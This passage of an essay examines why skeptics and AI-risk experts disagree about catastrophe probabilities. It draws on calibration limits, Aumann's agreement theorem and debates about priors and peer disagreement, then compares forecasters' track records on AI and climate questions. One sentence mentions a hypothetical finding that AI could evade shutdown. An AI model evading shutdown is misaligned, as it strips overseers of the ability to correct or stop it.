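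### Rare events leave less room

The two camps in the adversarial collaboration were only 20 percentage points apart, too close for Burdzy and Pal's formula to apply. A different limit is more relevant here because it depends on how common the event is.

Suppose two calibrated forecasters share a prior of 1%. After seeing evidence, each can reach 20% or more in at most 5% of cases. If either did so more often, the event would happen in more than 20% × 5% = 1% of all cases, contradicting the 1% prior. In general, a calibrated forecaster who starts at p can reach q or more in at most p/q of cases.

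A medical test can produce the largest share allowed. Among 10,000 people, 100 have a disease. The test is positive for all 100 and for 400 healthy people. A doctor who sees the results gives a 20% probability of disease for each of the 500 people who test positive and 0% for everyone else. Another doctor, who can't see the results, gives 1% for everyone. Both doctors are calibrated, but they differ by 19 points on the 5% of people who test positive and by 1 point on the rest.

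Burdzy and Pitman give an upper limit of 2p(1 − p) on the average gap between two calibrated forecasters, where p is the probability of the event. If p is 1%, the average gap can't exceed about 2 percentage points, so gaps of 20 points or more can occur in at most about 10% of cases. By the same formula, two people who are 20 points apart on every question in a set can both be calibrated only if the events happen at least 11% of the time.

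If both groups had started from a prior of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, they would have needed different evidence to reach their forecasts. To reach 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, the concerned group would have needed evidence about 25 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. To reach 0.12%, the skeptics would have needed evidence about 8 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is.

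The gap between the two camps more likely came from very different priors than from private evidence. Each camp could have held private evidence strong enough to explain the gap, but they exchanged arguments for eight weeks, and by the end they could mostly state each other's case. If private evidence had been the main cause, the gap should have shrunk much more than it did. If the camps did start with such different priors, their calibration can only be judged over a set of questions.

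### Why their averages have to match

A calibrated forecaster's average probability always equals the base rate. Suppose someone answers N questions and gives the probability fₖ to nₖ of them. Because they are calibrated, nₖfₖ of the events in that group happen. Adding up the groups gives the total number of events, and dividing by N gives:

average forecast = (1/N) Σ nₖfₖ = (number of events that happen)/N = base rate

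Nina, for example, says 100% on one roll in six and 20% on the other five. Her average is (100% + 5 × 20%)/6, or one third, which is how often the die shows a 1 or a 2. Omar's average is also one third.

Economists call this result the martingale condition. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) expresses it as a rule that the average of someone's beliefs after seeing the evidence must equal their prior. For one person this is the only restriction, since any spread of forecasts with the right average could come from some body of evidence.

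Two people who are calibrated on the same questions must therefore have the same average probability. If Nina gives higher probabilities than Omar on some questions, she has to give lower ones on others. If her average is 20% and his is 5%, the base rate can't equal both. The averages are 15 points apart, so at least one of them must differ from the base rate by at least 7.5 points.

The same argument works with money. Suppose there are 100 events, each with a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Nina thinks each ticket is worth 20 cents, and Omar thinks each is worth 5 cents. A trader can buy all 100 from Omar for $5, sell them to Nina for $20 and keep $15, whatever happens. Nina and Omar considered every trade fair, but together they have lost $15. Arieli and colleagues proved more generally that, for any number of people, a set of beliefs could have come from a common prior exactly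 when no trader can expect to profit from trades that every participant considers fair.

Two forecasters can give the same average probability and still disagree on smaller sets of questions. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a stricter test called cross-calibration, which groups questions by the pair of probabilities the forecasters gave. In their example, one forecaster gives a 40% chance of rising unemployment and another gives 30% for the same periods. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so if this disagreement keeps happening, at least one forecaster must fail the test.

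Omar is calibrated but fails this test. When he says 20% and Nina says 100%, the event always happens. He can't be blamed for that on the first few rolls, because he doesn't have her information. But if he can see her past forecasts and the outcomes, he should notice that she is always right when she says 100%. Cross-calibration therefore also tests whether people learn from each other's forecasts.

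A cross-calibration test is also harder to cheat than an ordinary calibration test. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a person who knows nothing about the weather can produce forecasts that pass an ordinary test, whatever the weather does. Feinberg and Stewart proved that someone without real knowledge will almost always fail a cross-calibration test when tested alongside a forecaster who knows the true probabilities.

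Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, describe a procedure for settling disagreements between two statistical models. It begins by finding a large group of cases in which one model's forecasts are substantially higher than the other's. The models' average forecasts for that group differ, so at least one average must differ from the observed frequency. Correcting that model reduces its squared error, and the procedure then repeats with the updated pair. The error can't keep falling forever, so the models must eventually agree on almost every case.

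The two sides may agree on something false, as Roth and colleagues acknowledge. If two models both give a 50% chance of rain every day, there is no disagreement to reconcile, even if a better forecaster could predict exactly which days will be wet. The procedure also requires both sides to accept the same data, or at least the same way of collecting it, and people who disagree about AI have not done so.

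### How many questions would it take?

Even a perfect forecaster who gives a 20% probability to each of 100 events won't always see exactly 20 of them happen, so the observed base rate will often differ from the forecast. If the events are independent, the number that happen has a standard deviation of √(Np(1 − p)), where N is the number of events and p is the probability of each.

Suppose Nina says 20% to all 100 questions, Omar says 5%, and ten of the events happen:

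| | Events expected | Standard error | Distance from ten events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina (20%) | 20 | 4.0 | 2.5 standard errors |
| Omar (5%) | 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 standard errors |

Both forecasts are more than two standard errors from the observed rate. If Nina's 20% were right, the chance of ten events or fewer would be about 0.6%. If Omar's 5% were right, the chance of ten or more would be about 3%. Both were therefore probably miscalibrated, Nina too high and Omar too low.

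No result could have been within two standard errors of both forecasts, because Nina needed between 12 and 28 events and Omar needed between 1 and 9. With only 20 questions, one or two events would be consistent with both forecasts. The ranges stop overlapping at about 70 questions.

Separating the two camps on AI would take even fewer questions, because 0.12% and 20% are so far apart. Twenty independent questions would be enough if the skeptics always said 0.12% and the concerned group always said 20%. If the concerned group were right, there would be only a 1% chance that none of the events happened. If the skeptics were right, there would be only a 2% chance that any did. But nobody has 20 independent chances of an AI catastrophe to observe.

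Combining many smaller questions about AI helps less than it seems to, because the answers often depend on the same few facts, such as how quickly AI improves. If every pair of Nina and Omar's 100 questions had a correlation of 0.1, the standard errors would be about 3.3 times as large, or 13 events for Nina and 7 for Omar. Ten events would then be less than one standard error from either forecast, so neither would look miscalibrated. For this purpose, the 100 questions would provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

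### Which questions belong in the set?

The argument about equal averages applies only when both people answer the same questions. If a skeptic is calibrated on elections and wars while a concerned researcher is calibrated on the results of machine learning experiments, their probabilities of AI catastrophe can differ by any amount without either person's record being evidence against their forecast.

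A long record on one subject can also hide poor calibration on another. Suppose a superforecaster is calibrated on 190 geopolitical questions and also gives 5% to each of ten AI questions, three of which resolve yes. Their average forecast on the AI questions was 25 percentage points too low, but their average over all 200 questions was only 1.25 points too low, which chance could easily explain.

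Separating the AI questions solves that problem, but there is no obvious place to stop dividing. Roth and colleagues describe the same difficulty with life insurance. An insurer estimating the chance that Alice will die within a year could look at women her age, narrow that group to those with high blood pressure, or also account for her weight, job and marital status. Each group has a different death rate, and a group that matched everything about Alice would contain only her.

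Almost no other questions are similar enough to the one about AI catastrophe to be grouped with it. It could be grouped with forecasts of human extinction, all of which have been wrong so far, or with forecasts of AI progress, some of which have been right. The two camps would probably choose different groups.

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Dawid lets the person testing a forecaster choose questions by almost any rule, as long as they decide whether to include each one before learning its answer. Otherwise they could include only events that didn't happen, and every forecaster's probabilities would look too high. People who list failed predictions of doom, or predictions that underestimated AI, usually chose them after learning the results.

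The XPT comes closest to a set of similar questions that both sides answered in advance. Its experts gave higher median probabilities than its superforecasters for extinction from both nuclear war and AI. If that pattern held across many independent risks, the two groups' medians could not both be calibrated. But there are only a few such risks, and the forecasts for most of them are so low that both groups expect nothing to happen. The equal-average result therefore makes it likely that at least one group is wrong about extreme risks in general, but it provides no practical way to find out which.

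Roth and colleagues consider an objection that applies here too. Suppose two models agree about 99% of people but disagree about the rest, including Kasey. Their agreement about everyone else doesn't help Kasey. Roth and colleagues answer that such cases are rare enough for a panel of experts to examine carefully. AI catastrophe is a case like Kasey's, but experts have already examined it at length and still disagree. It also matters far more than the ordinary questions on which forecasters agree.

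### Why confidence in one's own calibration isn't evidence

Dawid proved that anyone whose beliefs are consistent will expect to be calibrated, so neither side's trust in its own judgement should carry any weight.

His theorem concerns someone who forecasts one event a day and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Their beliefs are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. For any set of days chosen by the rule above, the forecaster believes with probability 1 that the difference between their average forecast and the share of events that happen will shrink to zero as the set grows.

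Someone who gives rain a 30% chance believes that their forecast is neither too high nor too low on average. They believe the same about tomorrow's forecast, whatever happens today. They therefore expect their errors to be due only to chance and to cancel out in the long run.

Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that they think the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below, and that over many days the maximum is above it 80% of the time. Most people would conclude that the forecasts are too low, but a forecaster whose beliefs are coherent and already take account of the past outcomes must still consider the next day an even bet and put the whole record down to bad luck. Dawid wrote that such a person must "completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated", however strong the evidence.

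In a published comment on the theorem, Joseph Kadane, also a statistician, stressed how little coherence requires. Someone who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent. They also expect to be perfectly calibrated, and in most places they will be wrong within days. Likewise, a skeptic and a concerned forecaster can both be certain that they are calibrated on the same set of questions, even when the equal-average result implies that at least one of them is miscalibrated.

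The theorem doesn't justify that certainty for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because nobody will learn the outcomes along the way. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without such feedback, a coherent person who regards a set of events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated on them only if they also regard the events as independent. Suppose someone gives each of ten AI disasters a 20% chance, and thinks that all ten will happen if AI is uncontrollable and none will if it isn't. They should expect either 100% or 0% of the disasters to happen, so they already know that their 20% forecasts will look miscalibrated on that set.

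Actual results are still a useful check on someone's beliefs. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats calibration as a minimal "sanity check", since forecasters who fail it are doing something wrong by their own standards. Dawid thought people should treat their beliefs like a computer program for medical diagnosis, using them while they seem to work and changing them when the results are clearly bad. He admitted that this is incoherent in the technical sense, and that nothing guarantees it will improve forecasts.

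Philosophers and statisticians still disagree about whether the theorem is a problem for Bayesian reasoning. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, argues that it makes Bayesians immodest. He shows that, under one mathematical definition of "typical", any forecasting method is miscalibrated on typical sequences of outcomes, yet Bayesian forecasters are certain they will be calibrated. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, reply that Belot's standard requires extreme beliefs about how frequencies behave in the long run. They propose calling an opinion modest if it changes with new facts in a way that can settle disputes with rival opinions.

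That standard is more practical for the disagreement about AI because it applies before anyone knows the outcome. Both camps partly met it in 2023 by naming events that would change their forecasts, though even their best crux for 2030 was expected to close little of the gap between their forecasts.

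## If disagreement survives discussion, is someone reasoning badly?

After eight weeks of discussion in 2023, the skeptics and the concerned group knew each other's probabilities and most of each other's arguments, yet their medians still differed by a factor of about 170. A theorem from 1976 seems to show that reasonable people can't disagree like this.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal. The theorem relies on three assumptions:

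- They have a common prior, so they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information.
- They update their beliefs by the rules of probability and honestly report the result.
- Their probabilities are common knowledge. Each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows theirs, knows that the other knows that they know, and so on without end.

Two people who tell each other their numbers and trust each other satisfy the last condition, even if they have different evidence and don't reveal it.

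To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Nina says 20% and Omar says 5%. Nina would say 20% in every situation that their common knowledge leaves open, whatever her private evidence, so she would also say 20% if she knew only that she was in one of those situations. Omar would likewise say 5% if he knew only that. But they would then have the same information, and people with a common prior and the same information can't give different numbers.

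### How two numbers become one

Suppose someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Nina and Omar forecast whether it is a 1 or a 4. Nina learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Omar learns only whether it is the 4. Each knows what kind of clue the other received. The card is the 1, and they announce their probabilities in turn:

| Speaker | Probability | What the listener can work out |
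|---|---|---|
| Nina | 1/2 | Nothing, because she would say this for a low or a high card |
| Omar | 1/3 | The card isn't the 4, or he would have said 100% |
| Nina | 1/2 | The card is low, because with a high card she would now know it was the 3 and say 0% |
| Omar | 1/2 | They agree |

Aumann used four equally likely possibilities like these to show why common knowledge matters. Before anyone speaks, Nina can work out that Omar's probability is 1/3, and Omar can work out that hers is 1/2. They still disagree, because Omar thinks the card might be the 3, in which case Nina wouldn't know whether his probability was 1/3 or 100%.

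In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) restate their 1982 proof that such exchanges always end in agreement if the number of possible situations is finite. Agreement can take a long time, though. In one example, one person says 3/4 and the other says 1/4, and both repeat themselves before the second switches to 3/4. The paper also proves that any finite exchange of probabilities could come from two rational people, as long as nobody contradicts a claim of complete certainty. So a transcript of two people repeating different numbers isn't enough to prove that either is irrational.

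Nina and Omar each treat the other's number as a clue to what the other has seen, rather than as a bargaining position, and sometimes both should become more confident. People can also agree without using all the evidence they hold between them. In an example from *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a commentary on the 1982 proof, two people each roll a die in private and forecast whether the results match. Both say 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although comparing dice would settle the question.

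*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition under which agreement brings people close to the estimate they would reach by combining all their evidence. Roughly, each person's evidence must become less useful the more of the other person's evidence is already known. The dice are the opposite case, because neither roll is useful without the other.

Conversations also don't have to be impossibly long. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two people with a common prior can get within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) very short messages. The number doesn't depend on how much they know. A 90% chance of agreeing to within 10 percentage points takes roughly a thousand messages, and a 99% chance of agreeing to within one point takes roughly a million. Ten points is a loose standard for rare events, since it would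 count 0.12% and 10% as agreement. Even a million bits is only about 20,000 words of ordinary text. The calculations are a bigger obstacle. The number of steps in Aaronson's method for people with limited computing power grows exponentially as ε and δ shrink, and he accepts that it isn't practical.

### Which assumption fails?

Aaronson gives an example of how far real conversations are from this ideal. Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%. If they meet Aumann's assumptions, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, but she shouldn't be able to predict that it will be lower than hers.

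By the same rule, a concerned forecaster who tells a skeptic "20%" should expect the skeptic's next estimate to be 20% on average. Nobody who took part in the 2023 project could have expected that. Aumann's assumptions allow for a single exchange in which forecasters barely update, but not for a failure to update that everyone can predict, so at least one of the assumptions must be false for these forecasters.

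Of the assumptions behind Aumann's theorem, the common prior is the most obvious candidate for failure here. The skeptics started from humanity's long survival and the concerned group from what happened to other species, and the theorem doesn't imply that people with different priors will converge.

Some of their evidence may also have been hard to put into words. A superforecaster might have a feel for how often alarming predictions turn out to be wrong, and an AI researcher for how AI systems behave in training. In theory, people can still convey this evidence through their forecasts, which reflect all their evidence, including the part they can't explain, but the listener also needs to know how much evidence is behind each forecast.

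Aumann illustrates this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. By Laplace's rule, someone who has seen one toss land heads gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and so does someone who has seen three heads in four tosses. Suppose Nina says 2/3, while Omar, who has seen one head in four tosses, says 1/3. If Nina saw four tosses, together they have seen four heads in eight, and both should say 1/2. If she saw only one, together they have seen two heads in five, and both should say 3/7, or about 43%. Omar doesn't know how many tosses Nina saw, so he may give more weight to his own. Similarly, neither camp knew how much experience the other's intuitions were based on.

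Doubts about the other person can keep two people from agreeing even when they share a prior. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* describes two people, Evens and Odds, who forecast whether a number from 1 to 6 is even. Evens learns whether it is in the pair 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, treats both numbers as equally likely, and always says 1/2. Odds learns only whether the number is in the lower or upper half. In the lower half, Odds treats the three numbers as equally likely and says 1/3. In the upper half, Odds would have an unusual prior that makes 5 four times as likely as 4 or 6, and would again say 1/3.

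The number is 1, so Evens and Odds have the same prior, and both know it. But Odds can't rule out a 3. If the number were 3, Evens would think that it might be 4 and that Odds might have the unusual prior. Because of that remote doubt, neither person learns anything from the other's stated probability, and they stay at 1/2 and 1/3 forever. If it were common knowledge that Odds always used the ordinary prior, hearing "1/3" would be enough to infer that the number was in the lower half, and they would soon agree on 1/2.

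A mistaken suspicion of dishonesty can do the same, as *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World* points out. In an experiment reported in *Diverging Opinions* (2012), people kept disagreeing even when they had enough information to agree. They used information they saw directly well but discounted what they could infer from other people's actions, apparently because they were too skeptical of those people's decision-making. The skeptics in 2023 may have done something similar when they said they would trust a demonstration of dangerous AI much more than a researcher's opinion. However, the experiment wasn't about forecasters, and some opinions deserve to be discounted.

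### Is lasting disagreement dishonest?

Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, argue that most lasting disagreements are dishonest, by which they mean that the disagreements come mainly from people breaking the standards of rationality they apply to others. A disagreement can be dishonest in this sense without anyone lying.

Cowen and Hanson start from the fact that Aumann's theorem changes little when most of its assumptions are weakened. Two people who are almost sure of each other's honesty can disagree only a little. People with biases should still agree if some rational part of their mind can recognise those biases and correct for them. Only a difference in priors allows large disagreements, so Cowen and Hanson look for a difference in priors that could explain disagreements about almost everything.

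Genes can't contain a separate opinion on every topic, but they could give people a general belief that they reason better than others. Chance factors, such as mood or how someone first heard about a subject, would then shape their opinions, because each person would trust their own first impression more than anyone else's. Cowen and Hanson mention a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People readily criticise such self-favoring beliefs in others, which is why Cowen and Hanson call them dishonest.

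Superforecasters have good scores and AI researchers have technical knowledge, so each side can cite some evidence that its judgement is better. But both sides know about this evidence, and if they disagree about how much weight each kind deserves, Cowen and Hanson's argument applies to that disagreement too.

The argument gives reason to suspect that someone is reasoning badly, but it is less useful for showing who should change their mind. Cowen and Hanson suggest looking for signs of self-deception, such as self-interest, strong emotion or an unwillingness to consider opposing arguments, but they admit that people will tend to notice the signs that favor their own side. The 2023 participants did well by some of these standards, since they spent weeks on opposing arguments and could mostly restate them. Cowen and Hanson also accept that their conclusion needn't worry anyone who considers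 self-favoring priors rational and stops criticising others for having them.

### Where do different priors come from?

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, considers two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. They attribute their disagreement to different priors. Each can then consider how they came to have their prior.

Hanson describes these beliefs about origins with a "pre-prior", q. His main condition is that someone's actual prior must equal their pre-prior after they learn which priors everyone received. Suppose I receive prior P and you receive P′. For any event E, my pre-prior must then satisfy:

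q(E | I get P, you get P′) = P(E)

q(E | I get P′, you get P) = P′(E)

If I think a swap would have been unrelated to whether E is true, the two left-hand sides are equal, so P(E) must equal P′(E). An astronomer can consistently keep a different prior only by believing that it tracks the size of the universe in a way the other astronomer's doesn't. Ordinary genetic inheritance doesn't support that belief, because whether the universe is infinite doesn't affect who inherits a gene for optimism.

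Suppose a skeptic thinks they would have joined the concerned group if they had made different friends at university, and that their choice of friends had nothing to do with how dangerous AI is. On Hanson's argument, the skeptic can't consistently treat the low prior as more reliable than the high one. The same applies to a concerned researcher who would have become a skeptic if they had joined a forecasting site, and who favors the high prior. Each may have learned something along the way, through scored questions or technical study, but Hanson's model counts that as information and not as part of the prior, so the other side should take it into account too.

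Not everyone accepts that priors need this kind of justification. Morris (1995) asks why economists let people have their own preferences but not their own probabilities. Morris adds, in a passage Lederman quotes, that apparently rational people publicly disagree all the time, so a theory that rules this out is likely to miss important features of the world. Lederman's example weakens the argument from public disagreement by showing that people can disagree publicly even with a common prior.

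Another reply is that beliefs about where priors come from also depend on a prior, so nobody can judge their own prior without relying on one. Learning that a prior was partly an accident is a reason to doubt it, but doesn't show what should replace it. The two camps would satisfy Hanson's condition if both moved to 20%, or if both moved to 0.12%.

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst goes further and argues that people can be rational even when they can predict that they will polarise. Dorst accepts that this means rejecting standard Bayesian assumptions, so the argument doesn't help a forecaster who wants to keep those assumptions and still disagree.

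### Would shared evidence bring them together?

Bayesians often reply that priors stop mattering once people share enough evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a version of this in 1962, which Nielsen and Stewart explain in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. It applies when two people see the same growing stream of evidence, that evidence will eventually settle every question under discussion, and neither person gives zero probability to anything the other considers possible. Each person then gives probability 1 to their opinions becoming arbitrarily close.

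A simple case shows how this works. Suppose a risky procedure causes a disaster in 5% of trials. Nina's initial belief is as strong as if she had already seen 2 disasters in 10 trials, and Omar's is as strong as if he had seen 1 in 800. They then watch the same trials:

| Shared trials | Disasters | Nina | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | 0.125% |
| 1 | 0 | 18% | 0.125% |
| 1 | 1 | 27% | 0.25% |
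| 1,000 | 50 | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% | 4.6% |

Their starting points hardly matter after 10,000 trials, but after one trial their estimates are still far apart. If that trial ends in disaster, the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 27. An AI catastrophe by 2100 is more like the single trial. The outcome will settle the question, but too late to help people decide what to do.

In the meantime, forecasters can share less direct evidence, including accidents, test results and the pace of progress. Nielsen and Stewart show that a finite amount of shared evidence can push rational people further apart. In their example, two polling experts give a party a 5/12 and a 7/12 chance of winning an election, then learn who won each party's primary. One expert thinks the first party chose its weaker candidate and lowers the forecast to 1/3, while the other thinks it chose its stronger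 candidate and raises the forecast to 2/3. The concerned participants were similarly divided over whether a finding that AI could evade shutdown would be bad news or a sign that safety testing worked.

The condition about zero probabilities is also stronger than it looks, because it applies to everything the evidence could bear on. Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality doesn't require people to agree so widely about what is possible. On the main question alone, forecasts of 20% and 0.12% satisfy the condition, but a forecast of exactly zero, which some XPT participants gave, does not.

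### Should equals split the difference?

Philosophers have studied a version of the problem that doesn't depend on Aumann's assumptions. They ask whether epistemic peers who reach different conclusions should change their minds. Two people are epistemic peers on a question if they have equally good evidence about it and are equally good at judging that evidence.

Adam Elga's answer is the equal weight view. People who consider each other peers should think, before any disagreement, that if they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The disagreement itself shouldn't change that. David Christensen also thinks peers should move their views towards each other's, because a peer's disagreement is evidence that one has misread the original evidence.

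If forecasters at 20% and 0.12% gave both forecasts equal weight, each would change their number a lot, but the result would depend on how they averaged. The ordinary average is about 10%, which is half the concerned forecaster's number and 84 times the skeptic's. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%, which is about a twelfth of the concerned forecaster's number and 14 times the skeptic's.

Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores how well each person reasoned. On his total evidence view, people should consider both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees. If the arguments about AI really support a probability near 0.12%, a skeptic who judged them correctly should move less than a concerned forecaster who misjudged them. The reverse is true if the arguments support 20%. His view seems fairer to whoever reasoned well, but it is hard to apply because each person thinks they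 did. Both should still move somewhat unless the original evidence is overwhelming.

A third position, permissivism, is that the same evidence can support more than one rational response. Its opponents defend uniqueness, which the philosopher Roger White (quoted by Lederman) describes as the claim that there is only one rational attitude to any proposition given one's total evidence. A permissivist can say that the skeptic and the concerned forecaster chose different but reasonable reference classes, and that neither made a mistake. This fits the 2023 discussions, in which each side understood the other's case but found it unpersuasive.

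Permissivism needs some limit, though. If the evidence permits both 0.12% and 20%, it isn't obvious why it rules out one in a billion or 99%. Cowen and Hanson point out that without limits on priors, almost any belief counts as rational. Someone who accepts that both numbers are reasonable also has to explain why they act on their own. A permissivist can answer that everyone has to start from some prior and that moving to the middle would be just as arbitrary, but this helps little when a government has to choose a policy.

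All of this assumes that the two forecasters are peers, but either could use the dispute itself to deny that. The concerned forecaster could say that anyone who gives such an obvious danger a 0.12% chance must have poor judgement, and the skeptic could say the same of anyone who gives it 20%. Christensen thinks people should judge someone's reliability on a question without relying on their own reasoning about that question, since otherwise they could treat every disagreement as proof of their own superiority. Gus, the skeptic who gave little weight to alignment researchers partly because he found their arguments unconvincing, came close to breaking this rule.

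A mistake that is independent of the disagreement is a fair reason to trust a forecaster less. For example, someone might give extinction a higher probability than existential catastrophe, which includes extinction. Both sides can see that error whatever they think about AI.

Elga accepts that in complicated disputes the rule can leave people with too little evidence to judge each other's reliability. People who disagree about a political question usually disagree about many related ones too, and once they set all of those aside, they may have no basis for calling each other equals. The forecasters have the same problem. If they set aside the speed of AI progress, the goals AI might develop and how society would respond, what remains is mostly that the skeptics have better forecasting records and the concerned group knows more about AI. Neither group would have to treat the other as a peer,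 but neither would have good grounds for claiming to be better.

### Irrational, inaccurate or miscalibrated?

People who criticise a forecast often run together three different charges. A forecaster is irrational if their probabilities don't fit together or don't respond properly to their evidence. The other two charges are about results: a poor Brier score for inaccuracy, and a mismatch with frequencies for miscalibration. None of these implies either of the others, as three invented forecasters show:

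| Forecaster | Rational? | Brier score | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 100% to ten events because of a lucky charm, and all ten happen | No | 0 | Yes |
| Says 50% for each toss of a fair coin | Yes | 0.25 | Yes |
| Gives 90% or 10% on the basis of a medical test that is in fact always right | Yes | 0.01 | No |

The person with the lucky charm has perfect accuracy and calibration but no good reason for the forecasts. The coin forecaster does no better than someone who says 50% to every question, but nobody could reasonably do better on a fair coin. The third forecaster is a doctor whose only available study found that the test was right 90% of the time. Patients given a 90% chance of disease always have it and patients given a 10% chance never do, so the doctor is miscalibrated by 10 points in both groups. The doctor's forecasts are still far more accurate than the coin forecaster's.

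One of the two forecasts about AI will turn out to be less accurate than the other. If a catastrophe happens, the squared error will be 0.64 for the 20% forecast and 0.998 for the 0.12% forecast. If it doesn't, the errors will be 0.04 and about 0.000001. Neither result would prove that the less accurate forecaster had reasoned badly or was miscalibrated.

Irrationality is sometimes easier to detect in advance. The skeptic who expected to become more worried could see, without waiting for 2100, that this expectation was inconsistent with their current forecast. But correcting the inconsistency raised the forecast only to one in a million, still 200,000 times lower than the concerned group's median.

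## Does a good record on other subjects carry over to AI?

Nobody can score a forecast of an AI catastrophe yet, but by late 2026 the outcomes of enough other AI forecasts were known to test the people who made them. Superforecasters' skill carried over to AI only in part. On a mix of subjects, they were about as accurate as specialists, but they underestimated the probability of rapid AI progress, as did most other people, including most AI researchers.

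### Calibration differs from subject to subject

In October 2026 a team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University published an unusually large test of calibration in the journal PNAS. It covered 1,014,122 forecasts on twelve subjects over ten years, from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents on a $1 contract is a 70% forecast. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, reports that events happened about as often as forecast, on horizons from hours to years.

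The forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). After that, calibration stayed about the same, and accuracy rose mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen, which is called resolution.

Calibration was worse within some subjects. The platforms gave probabilities that were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. The published abstract, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), places these errors in "highly consequential areas". Calibration can also depend on the platform. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that calibration varied with trade size in political contracts on Kalshi, but that this pattern did not hold up on Polymarket.

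These results are about crowds, so they don't show how well any individual's skill carries over. They show that a forecasting platform can be well calibrated overall and still be biased on a particular subject.

An older tournament shows how forecasts for technology could be too high even though most of the well-known errors on AI were underestimates. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of AI questions from Metaculus, with cash prizes. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts taken together were neither too high nor too low.

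Prieto doubts that all of these measures have much to do with AI. Some of the computing questions, for example, were about a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also closed before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Metaculus forecasters did worse in this tournament than on the rest of the site. Their average score was 0.70 on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better and a forecast that treats every answer as equally likely scores 0. Across all the site's questions with numerical answers, the average was 2.17. The AI questions may have been harder, or people may have put less work into them. On an earlier set of AI questions, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77, but only 11 of those questions had numerical answers.

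### The XPT's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers, on subjects including AI, climate technology and nuclear weapons. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned in 2022 to what actually happened on four of the AI questions:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
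|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated how well AI would do on all four questions. On average, superforecasters gave the actual outcome a probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%.

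The groups were, however, almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have put them around the 3rd percentile of XPT participants. This is good evidence that forecasting skill carries over to some extent, because superforecasters matched specialists on the specialists' own subjects.

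Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend, which makes their record less impressive. But many of the questions asked about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suited these formulas. The group median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

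The climate questions make the experts' better results on AI harder to interpret, because both groups expected too much progress in climate technology and the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

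The experts expected faster progress in AI and climate technology than the superforecasters did, which made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have understood AI better. But specialists may also tend to expect a lot from the technology they study, in which case the AI experts were partly lucky that theirs advanced quickly.

### Do four surprises show miscalibration?

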